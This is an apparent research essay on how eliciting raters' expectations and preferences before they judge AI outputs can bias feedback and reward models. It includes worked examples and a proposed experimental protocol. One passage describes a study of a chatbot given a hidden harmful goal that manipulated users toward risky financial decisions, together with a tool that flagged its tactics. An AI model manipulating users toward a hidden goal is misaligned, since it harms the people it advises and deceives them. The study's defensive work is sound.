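A simple calculation supports him. Suppose a person's estimates have a typical error of 20 points, an AI's have a typical error of 10, and their errors are unrelated. The best weighted average gives the AI's estimate 80% of the weight and has a typical error of about 9. If answering first makes the person more attached to her own estimate, so that she gives the AI's only half the weight, her typical error is about 11, which is worse than the 10 she would get by copying the AI.

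But copying is a problem if the purpose is to find out how good the AI is. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions with 80% accuracy, and a rater is right 70% of the time on her own. If she copies the AI, she'll agree with it every time, and a developer who treats her answers as correct will conclude that it's perfect. If she answers before seeing the AI's answer, and their mistakes are unrelated, she'll agree with it this often:

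0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%

A developer who knows that she is right 70% of the time can calculate from the 62% that the AI's true accuracy is 80%. If she and the AI tend to make the same mistakes, this method will overestimate the AI's accuracy. Answering first can therefore help a developer evaluate the tool even if it makes a radiologist less likely to reach the right diagnosis.

### Do early outputs bias later feedback?

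People also form expectations from the first few outputs they see, even if nobody asks them anything. Nourani, Roy and colleagues tested this with 110 students in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI* (2021). Using an AI system that could search 30 cooking videos, the students had to work out whether kitchen staff were following rules, such as a limit on how many days a week they could use pineapple.

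All the students had the same list of rules, but some started with rules the system was good at checking and others with rules it was bad at checking. Those who saw its strengths first made more mistakes, apparently because they trusted it too much. Those who saw its weaknesses first underestimated how well it recognised the things it was good at. The order explained only about 6% of the variation in each case. Showing students how the system had reached its conclusions didn't remove these effects.

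Nourani, Hashky and Ragan repeated the experiment with 376 people in *User Profiling in Human-AI Design* (2024). Those who saw the system's strengths first again made more mistakes, but this time the order had no significant overall effect on how accurate people thought the system was. The order therefore seems to affect people's work more reliably than their opinion of the system.

Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, found much smaller effects on feedback. Their participants looked at blurred photos in which an AI had supposedly drawn a box around a person's face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it to the right place.

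In the first experiment, 359 people each saw 40 photos, and the AI placed 60% of the boxes correctly. For one group, its accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second. For another it fell from 80% to 40%, and for a third it stayed at 60%. The quality of the feedback was almost the same across groups, with participants' boxes covering an average of 76% of the face in the first two and 75% in the third. Their trust in the AI was about 3.1 on a seven-point scale in all three groups.

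The clearest effect was on difficult photos where the AI's box was wrong. People who had seen most of the mistakes early ended with boxes that overlapped the AI's by 19%, compared with 24% in the other two groups. In a second experiment, 354 people saw one set of photos, waited while the AI supposedly received an update, and then saw another set. The AI's accuracy before the update did not significantly affect how much they agreed with it afterwards.

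Beck and colleagues also found little sign that first impressions mattered. The AI's first three figures were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half, but this made no meaningful difference to how people judged the next seven figures.

Pesenti and colleagues point out that the students in the 2021 kitchen study chose which videos to inspect and couldn't correct the system. The results may also differ because the AI was easier to check in some studies than in others. People can check a box against the photo or an emissions figure against the table, but to check a rule about pineapples without the AI, a student might have to watch all 30 videos. Plausibly, people rely more on their first impressions when checking is slow. This would also explain why the clearest effect in the face experiments appeared only on difficult photos, though nobody has tested the explanation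 directly.

If it's right, a survey should affect ratings more the harder an output is to verify. For example, stating high expectations might have little effect on how a programmer rates a function she can run, but more effect on how she rates a long summary of a report she hasn't read.

### Surveys before rating tasks

None of these experiments randomly assigned raters to answer or skip a survey about their preferences or expectations before judging the same AI output. PRISM can't provide this comparison because all of its participants answered the survey first.

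In the 2024 kitchen study, everyone answered 98 questions about their personality, knowledge of AI and feelings about it before starting the task. Nourani and colleagues worried that reading negative statements about AI just before using the system could bias people, and considered this when ordering the questionnaires. But the study had no group that skipped the questions, so there's no way to know whether they affected how people used the system.

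Nourani and colleagues used the answers to sort people into "AI Skeptics" and "AI Optimists". The two groups did about equally well on the task, unlike the sceptics and enthusiasts in Beck and colleagues' experiment. The sceptics' fear of AI fell significantly after they used the system, which the researchers suggest may reflect the sceptics' earlier lack of experience. But a high fear score had helped to put these people in the sceptical group, so regression to the mean would have produced some of the fall.

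Beck and colleagues accidentally came close to running a direct test. They waited a week between their attitude survey and the main task so the survey wouldn't prime people. Only 39% of those surveyed came back, so the researchers filled the remaining places with about 1,550 people who had never seen the survey.

The new people, who hadn't taken the survey, performed about as well as the surveyed people who liked AI most, and worse than the sceptics. The survey may have made some people more alert to the AI's mistakes, but this comparison can't isolate its effect because the groups also differed in other ways. The surveyed group came from a sample that matched the US adult population by age, sex and ethnicity, and its members had chosen to return a week later. Neither was true of the new people. The researchers could have measured the survey's effect by randomly withholding it from half of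 the original sample.

For now, the best guesses have to come from other settings. In political surveys, asking first reduced the measured effects by about 20%. That figure measures changes in opinion, so it may not apply to ratings of an AI's answers.

### What a reward model would learn

Even if answering first does affect ratings, that doesn't necessarily harm training. Suppose a rater scores answers out of 10, and each score is a weighted average of the answer's quality and the expectation she stated beforehand:

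rating = (1 − w) × quality + w × stated expectation

Suppose that she said she expected an 8, and that w, the weight on her expectation, is 0.25. (These numbers are invented.) She then rates two answers:

| Quality | Calculation | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 8 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 | 5.0 |

Both ratings are too high, and the gap between them has shrunk from 2 points to 1.5, but the better answer still has the higher rating. A reward model trained on these ratings would overestimate how good the answers are but rank them correctly.

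The smaller gap could make training less effective. Developers often combine the reward with a penalty for changing the system too much, and shrinking every gap by a quarter has the same effect as raising that penalty by a third. They can offset this by lowering the penalty. If the rater instead chooses between the two answers, and her choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, she will pick the better one 82% of the time instead of 88%. The reward model will then need more comparisons to learn the ranking with the same confidence.

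The survey causes only part of this distortion. Suppose she would have given her expectation a weight of 0.15 even if nobody had asked about it, and stating it added another 0.10. Without the survey, her ratings would have been 6.3 and 4.6. The survey raised them by 0.2 and 0.4 points, and the rest of the distortion came from holding the expectation.

High expectations could also make her harsher. If she judges each answer by how far it falls short of what she hoped for, w might be −0.25, and her ratings would be 5.5 and 3. The gap would then grow to 2.5 points, but the ranking would still be correct.

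A constant expectation can't change the ranking, because it adds the same amount to every rating. But people may expect different things from different systems. Suppose a rater expects an 8 from a famous assistant and a 4 from an unknown one, and her rating is a weighted average, with a weight of 0.25 on her expectation and 0.75 on the answer's quality. She would rate an answer of quality 5 from the famous assistant at 5.75, and an answer of quality 6 from the unknown one at 5.5. A reward model trained on these ratings would learn to give higher scores to whatever is typical of the famous assistant's answers, such as their tone or formatting. Hiding the assistants' names would prevent this, unless she can recognise the assistants by their style.

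Preferences for particular features can do more damage. Suppose a rater says beforehand that she likes short answers, and saying so makes her add 1.5 points to a short answer of quality 5. She then rates it 6.5, above a long answer of quality 6. A reward model trained on her ratings learns to add 1.5 points for being short, even to answers she has never seen. A system trained on that reward would leave out any explanation that adds less than 1.5 points of quality, even when a user needs it.

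Whether this is a mistake depends on what she would have done without the survey. If she likes short answers so much that she would have added 1.5 points anyway, the reward model has learned something true about her. If she would have added only 0.5, the short answer would have got 5.5 and lost, so the survey changed the result. We can't tell these cases apart from the ratings alone. In PRISM, people who wrote that they wanted shorter answers gave less weight to length, but that could reflect a real preference or a wish to be consistent.

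The effect on a whole group of raters depends on whether their stated preferences differ. Suppose half say they like short answers and add 1.5 points to the short one, while the other half say they like detail and add 1.5 points to the long one. The short answer then averages 5.75 and the long one 6.75, which is the original 1-point gap. The short answer would get the higher average only if more than five-sixths of the raters said they preferred short answers. A badly worded question could produce a majority that large.

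It takes much less to change the result if raters only choose between the two answers. Raters who say they like short answers prefer the short one by half a point, and those who say they like detail prefer the long one by 2.5 points, but each rater casts one vote. If everyone picks the answer they would have rated higher, the short answer wins once more than half of the raters say they like short answers.

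## How can first answers be collected with the least distortion?

Asking someone what she expects from a coding assistant makes her think about it. But researchers can choose whom to ask, when to ask and how people give their answers. Most of these choices remove one distortion but either take more money or time or lose information about individual people.

| Remedy | What it helps with | What it costs | What it leaves unsolved |
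|---|---|---|---|
| Ask only a random part of the sample | Shows whether asking changed later answers | No individual priors for everyone else | The people who answered early may still be affected |
| Estimate the prior from a separate group | Nobody who sees the demonstration answers twice | Extra participants | Nobody's own change is visible |
| Ask in an earlier session | Gives people time to forget their answer | Dropouts and a second payment | Views may change between sessions |
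| Ask for a range or distribution | Shows how sure people are | A longer, harder question | People may stick to their range |
| Use a slider without a starting value | Removes the pull of a preset number | Nobody can skip the question by leaving the slider alone | People can remember where they put it |
| Hide the earlier answer | Makes copying harder | More accidental movement | People can still remember it |
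| Pay for accuracy | Gives people a reason to answer carefully | Money, and explanations that can mislead | Preferences have no correct answer to pay for |

### Asking some people, or different people

If researchers ask only a random 300 of 1,000 viewers the early question, the other 700 have no earlier answer to anchor on or defend. Researchers can use the 700 to estimate the demonstration's average effect and the 300 to see who changed and by how much. If they also include a group that doesn't see the demonstration, split the same way, they can estimate how much the early question changed what viewers learned, although that takes a large sample.

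Collecting first answers from a separate group reduces distortion further, because nobody who sees the demonstration answers beforehand. As in any post-only study, comparing the groups gives the average change but not each person's. Researchers can estimate individual change more closely by comparing programmers with programmers and beginners with beginners, but two programmers can have very different priors.

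Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, used a separate group to check their main group. The 545 participants in the main group read five transcripts from a 1950s game show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person. After guessing who was telling the truth, participants saw an AI's guesses and could switch to them. The AI was right about one, two or three of the five transcripts, depending on the participant's group, and only half the participants learned its accuracy.

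The researchers wanted to know how many of the AI's guesses people thought were right. They moved this question to the end because they worried that people who stated a belief would then act to match it. To see whether the timing mattered, they recruited another 180 people, who answered just before seeing the AI's guesses and earned $1.50 if their answer was right.

People gave similar answers whether they were asked early or late, typically expecting the AI to be right about three transcripts out of five. Yet answering early significantly changed how often people switched to the worst AI's guesses, and how much their accuracy changed as a result. Asking a question early can therefore affect what people do next even if it doesn't change their answers. The payment may have contributed, since only the early group received it. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because only 60 of the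 180 people saw the worst AI's guesses, and half of those 60 learned how accurate it was.

### Asking earlier

Collecting first answers in an earlier session gives people time to forget what they said. Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Priming Bias Versus Post-Treatment Bias in Experimental Designs*, recommend this when researchers can afford it. They warn that some priming effects last for weeks, but cite experiments by Sheagley and Clifford, who found similar results whether they asked about people's characteristics just before the treatment or in an earlier survey.

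The main drawback of leaving a gap between sessions is that people drop out. In Beck and colleagues' study, only 39% of people came back after a week. At that rate, a study needs to start with about 2,560 people to have 1,000 in its second session. Researchers should assign people to groups only after they return, so that those who drop out can't unbalance the groups. The people who return may still be unusual, perhaps because they like AI more than those who don't.

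A long gap also gives people's beliefs time to change before they see the system. If a company releases a much better assistant between two sessions a week apart, some people's first answers will be out of date by the second session. Researchers could estimate the average change from a group that never sees the system, but they couldn't tell which viewers had read the news.

It's easier to put other questions between the first answer and the exposure. Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026) did this in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, a study of 488 people who asked a chatbot for advice. The chatbot had a hidden, harmful goal, such as steering someone who asked about money towards risky decisions. Some participants used an interface called DISARM, which pointed out the chatbot's manipulative tactics during the conversation.

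Before the conversation, participants rated how true they thought eight statements were and how confident they felt. They then answered questions about their use of and trust in AI, which the researchers hoped would make the earlier ratings less prominent in their minds. After the conversation, they rated one of the statements again. People who saw DISARM's warnings moved 78% less towards the chatbot's goal than people who didn't.

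Both groups answered the same questions in between, so the experiment doesn't show whether those questions helped. Jordan and colleagues found no benefit from a gap of up to about 20 short questions. The topic of the extra questions matters too. Smith and colleagues asked participants whether AI assistants are honest about their aims, which may have made participants more suspicious of the chatbot they were about to meet. Questions about commuting would have filled the time with less risk of this.

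The way participants chose their topic also affects the 78% figure. The system offered them the statements they had rated lowest for belief and confidence, so regression to the mean would tend to raise the second ratings in both groups. As an invented example, suppose ratings rose by an average of 20 points without warnings and 4.4 with them, and 3 points of each rise came from regression to the mean. The chatbot would then have moved people by 17 points and 1.4 points, a reduction of 92%. The difference between the groups is 15.6 points either way, so it is safer to report than the percentage.

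### Changing how people answer

Someone who types "30%" has a definite number to repeat later. Researchers can avoid this by asking her to distribute ten tokens among ranges of possible success rates. Suppose she puts two on 0–20%, five on 20–40% and three on 40–60%. Using the midpoints, her average expectation is:

(2 × 10 + 5 × 30 + 3 × 50)/10 = 32%

The same answer has a standard deviation of 14 points, which researchers can use to measure how sure she is. She never states the figure of 32%, so she may feel less bound by it. This is plausible but needs testing, because she might put the tokens back where they were.

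A slider's starting position can matter even when it looks neutral. Bhattacharya and colleagues asked people how confident they were in their guesses, using a slider that started at 50. People who left it there earned about $0.75 whether their guess was right or wrong, and the most anyone could earn was about $1. A careless participant and an unsure one could therefore give the same answer. Hiding the slider's handle until people click makes them choose a position.

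*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, a study from November 2025, went further and prevented participants from choosing 50%. This made them take a side, so the researchers could count how many people switched. But a participant with no opinion had to invent a slight one, and she counted as having switched even if she moved only two points, from 49% to 51%. Someone who went from 51% to 99% didn't count as having switched. The researchers also measured how far people moved, which avoids this problem.

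The same study marked participants' first answers on the scale when they gave their second. The mark helps people who want to keep their answer find it again, so small changes are less likely to be slips. The study counted a belief as unchanged only if the two answers were identical, and without the mark many people would have missed by a point or two. But the mark also reminds people of a number they might have forgotten, which could strengthen both anchoring and consistency pressure. Its effect is unknown because every participant saw it. Showing it to a random half would have revealed whether it discouraged people from changing their answers.

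Researchers can also hide the first answer and allow for accidental slips when they analyze the data. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, counted people as having changed their answer only if they moved by at least the width of the slider's handle, which was 3.5% of the scale. This threshold is useful for counting how many people changed their answer. For measuring the average change, it's better to keep every movement, since random slips in both directions should cancel out.

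### Paying for accuracy

Payment gives people a reason to think before they answer, at least when the answer can be checked against a fact. But it doesn't reliably overcome the wish to be consistent. In Falk and Zimmermann's pea experiment, students earned money for accuracy, yet many still stayed close to a bad first guess.

Explaining the payment can also make answers worse. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2020) tested this with 299 students in *Belief Elicitation*. In each of ten rounds, a computer chose a red or a blue urn. The students learned the probability of red, such as 8 in 10, and then had to say how likely red was, so anyone who understood the task could repeat the number.

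Students could win $8, and their chance of winning depended on the probability they reported, q:

chance of winning if the urn is red = 1 − (1 − q)²

chance of winning if the urn is blue = 1 − q²

Economists like this rule because honesty gives the best overall chance of winning, whether or not a person dislikes risk. Here is what happens when the true probability of red is 80%:

| Reported probability | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance |
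|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

A student who reports 70% gives up 5 percentage points of a chance at $8 if the urn is red and gains 15 if it's blue. That can look like a good deal to someone who forgets that blue is much less likely. The mistake also costs only 8 cents on average, because it lowers the overall chance of winning the $8 by one percentage point.

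All the students heard that honest answers gave them the best chance of winning. The groups differed in how much else they learned about the rule:

| What students learned about the payment | Answers that differed from the true probability |
|---|---|
| Only that honesty gave the best chance | 20.6% |
| A description of the rule in words | 24.5% |
| Exact chances, with a calculator to combine them | 32.5% |
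| Exact chances, without a calculator | 41.5% |

A fifth group started without the details but saw their chances of winning after each round. Their error rate rose from about 22% in the first two rounds to 34% in the last two, so the students seem to have learned to make the mistake.

Many of the errors were towards 50%. When the true probability wasn't 50%, 28% of answers from students who saw the exact chances were too close to 50%, compared with 7% from students who didn't. In a before-and-after study, this could make people seem to learn less than they did. Suppose a viewer expects a 20% success rate, sees 80% and then expects 50%, so her learning rate is 0.5. If she reports her prior as 30% and her posterior correctly, researchers will calculate a rate of 0.4, because she seems to have moved 20 points across a gap of 50.

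Danz and colleagues paid every group, so their experiment shows the effect of explaining a payment, not of offering one. The task, copying a stated probability, was also easier than working out what you think about an AI. Still, it is reasonable to tell people that honest answers pay best, provided this is true, and to offer the details on request. In the group that received no details, only one of 60 students asked for them. The disadvantage is that people have to trust the researchers' claim.

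Asking a simple question, without paying for the answer, may sometimes be enough. Bhattacharya and colleagues cite a 2021 review by Charness and co-authors, which found no clear evidence that complicated payment rules produce more accurate beliefs than just asking.

### Asking for the prior afterwards

Asking people what they had expected only after the demonstration is over avoids influencing the demonstration, but makes their answers subject to hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know how something turned out to believe they had expected it. In the 1970s, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to predict the results of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. When the students later tried to recall their predictions, they tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they thought had happened.

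A viewer who expected the assistant to succeed at 30% of its tasks, then watched it succeed at 80%, might misremember her original estimate as 50%. If she now expects 60%, researchers who rely on her memory will record a gain of 10 points instead of 30.

Her understanding of the scale may also change. Before the demonstration, she might rate the assistant's ability 7 out of 10 because she thinks a 10 means finishing lines of code quickly. Then she watches it build a whole program and expects much more of a 10. If researchers now ask how she would have rated it before the demonstration, she might say 3. That answer is easier to compare with her new rating because both use the same scale, but researchers can't tell how much of the change comes from the new scale and how much from bad memory. They can reduce the problem by asking how many of 100 specified tasks the assistant will complete, since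 that means much the same thing before and after.

In a study that first appeared in 2021, Vodrahalli and colleagues had participants judge paintings, city photos, sarcastic comments and people's incomes before and after receiving advice. Everyone got the same advice, but some were told it came from an AI and others that it came from humans. To measure prior belief, the researchers asked participants whether they thought an AI or the average person would do better at the task. They asked this at the end so that the question wouldn't reveal that there were two possible sources of advice.

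People who thought their source was better at the task were more likely to revise their answers. But the researchers asked for this opinion after the tasks, so people might have followed an AI's advice first and then decided that AI must be good at the task. To check, the researchers asked a small number of participants the question both before and after the tasks. They found no systematic change, and the early answers also predicted who would revise.

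This is reassuring about that question, but the check was easy to pass. Participants never learned whether they or their advisers had been right, so hindsight had little chance to bias their answers. Watching an assistant succeed or fail in a demonstration gives people much more reason to revise their memories. The same participants also answered both times, and they could have kept their answers similar to be consistent. Finally, the researchers compared the answers using a fitted line that gives little or no weight to points far from the main trend, which could hide a minority whose answers changed a lot.

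### Traits that might change

Researchers often want to know whether a demonstration affects some kinds of people more than others. Age and programming experience are easy to collect, since a ten-minute video won't change them and recruitment companies often have them on file. Scepticism about AI is harder to measure, because asking about it before the demonstration may prime people to watch sceptically, while asking afterwards may record an answer the demonstration has already changed.

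The second problem can be surprisingly large. Suppose a study has 100 sceptics and 100 other people in each of its exposed and unexposed groups, and everyone says whether they would use the assistant:

| | Unexposed | Exposed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
| Others | 50% | 60% | 10 points |

The demonstration's effect is 20 points larger for sceptics than for the others. Suppose the researchers ask about scepticism only at the end, and 20 of the 40 exposed sceptics who would use the assistant no longer call themselves sceptical. Then 20 of the 80 remaining sceptics would use it (25%), compared with 80 of the 120 others (67%). The effect now appears to be 15 points for sceptics and 17 for the others. The 20-point difference has disappeared, even though only a tenth of the exposed people changed how they described themselves.

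Blackwell and colleagues calculate how far such a difference could be from the truth. In this example, each group's effect must be between −100 and +100 points, so the difference between the groups must be between −200 and +200. If researchers ask about the trait early and assume nothing about priming, their data don't narrow this range, because the question could have changed everyone's later answer. If they ask late, the range can never be narrower than −100 to +100.

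Those ranges are useless in practice, so researchers have to add assumptions. One is that early questions push people in only one direction, for example by making some of them less willing to use the assistant and nobody more willing. Researchers can then choose a limit, θ, on the share of people in any group whose answer changed. The true effect in each group is within θ of the measured effect, and the true difference between the groups is within 2θ:

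measured difference − 2θ ≤ true difference ≤ measured difference + 2θ

If the measured difference is 20 points and the limit is 5%, the true difference is between 10 and 30 points. If the limit is 10%, it's between 0 and 40, so the researchers can no longer be sure that sceptics respond more. They don't know the real share, but readers can see how much priming it would take to overturn the result. Ordinary sampling error would make these ranges wider.

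The third option is a randomised-placement design, which randomly assigns people to answer the trait question before or after exposure. Horowitz and Klaus used it in Kenya to test whether a campaign speech about land rights appealed more to people who felt insecure about their land. In the group that Blackwell and colleagues reanalysed, 188 people answered the land question before the speech and 187 after it. The speech's effect seemed to be 25 to 50 percentage points larger among people who felt insecure about their land, depending on the analysis.

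Among people who answered early, the estimated difference stayed above zero until about 20% could have been primed, although sampling error alone put zero within the confidence interval. Among those who answered late, the estimate stayed above zero only until 7% had changed their answer about land. The researchers considered 12% a reasonable guess, and at that level the true difference could be anywhere from −102 to +114 points.

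Random placement lets researchers estimate the average effects of asking early and of the speech on the trait. The dilemma remains because nobody provides both an unprimed reaction and an unaltered description of themselves. But the estimates give researchers some evidence for choosing their assumptions, and researchers can assign more people to whichever group they expect to be less biased. They can also randomize placement in a pilot study and use the results to choose one position for the main study.

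### A protocol for 1,000 people

Suppose a company wants to know how a demonstration affects people's expectations of its coding assistant, and whether asking about those expectations biases their later ratings. Its 1,000 participants will all see the demonstration and rate the assistant's answers in one session. The company tosses a coin three times for each participant to set the order of their tasks, which creates eight groups of about 125.

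The first coin toss decides who gives their expectations and preferences before seeing the assistant. Half the participants estimate how many of 100 coding tasks the assistant will complete and how far off that estimate might be. They also say how sceptical they are about AI and whether they prefer short or long answers. The other half spend the same time answering questions about commuting.

The second toss determines which video comes next. Half see the demonstration, and half see an equally long video about something else. The second group will see the demonstration after they have answered everything.

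The third toss decides which task comes first, because stating an expectation just before rating could affect the ratings, and reading the assistant's answers could affect expectations. Half the participants estimate the assistant's success rate straight after the video and then rate 12 of its answers, six short and six long. The other half rate the answers first. People who skipped the early questions about scepticism and answer length get them after both tasks.

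Everyone uses a slider without a starting value, and nobody sees their earlier estimate. The company picks one of each person's estimates at random and pays $2 if it's within 5 points of the assistant's score on 100 tasks that nobody has seen. It tells people that their best guess gives them the best chance of being paid, and gives the details to anyone who asks.

| Question | People used | Comparison |
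|---|---|---|
| How much does the demonstration change expectations? | No early questions, estimate before rating (250) | Estimates after the demonstration and after the other video |
| Does asking early change how much people learn? | Everyone who estimates before rating (500) | The effect of the demonstration with and without early questions |
| Who learns most? | Early questions, estimate before rating (250) | Each person's change and distance from the evidence, after each video |
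| Does the demonstration change ratings? | No early questions, rating before estimate (250) | Ratings after the demonstration and after the other video |
| Does asking early change ratings? | Everyone who rates before estimating (500) | Ratings with and without early questions |
| Does stating an expectation just before rating change ratings? | No early questions (500) | Ratings from people who estimated first and people who rated first |

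Because opposite preferences can cancel out in average ratings, the company should also calculate the gap between each person's ratings of short and long answers. If stating a preference strengthens it, these gaps should vary more among people who answered early.

The company asks the scepticism question early for some people and late for others, chosen at random. It can use the early answers to compare sceptics with other people, then check how strong a priming effect would overturn the result. People asked late have already rated the assistant's 12 answers, so their responses may reflect those ratings as well as the demonstration.

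If estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points, the study has an 80% chance of detecting a demonstration effect of about 9 points. If the demonstration raises expectations by 20 points, the study could detect whether asking early halves that increase, but would probably miss a reduction of a fifth. If people's average ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 15, the study could detect a shift of about 4 points from asking early. Because it could easily miss a smaller distortion, the company should decide in advance to take its main estimate of the demonstration's effect from people who skipped the early questions, even if the test finds no distortion.
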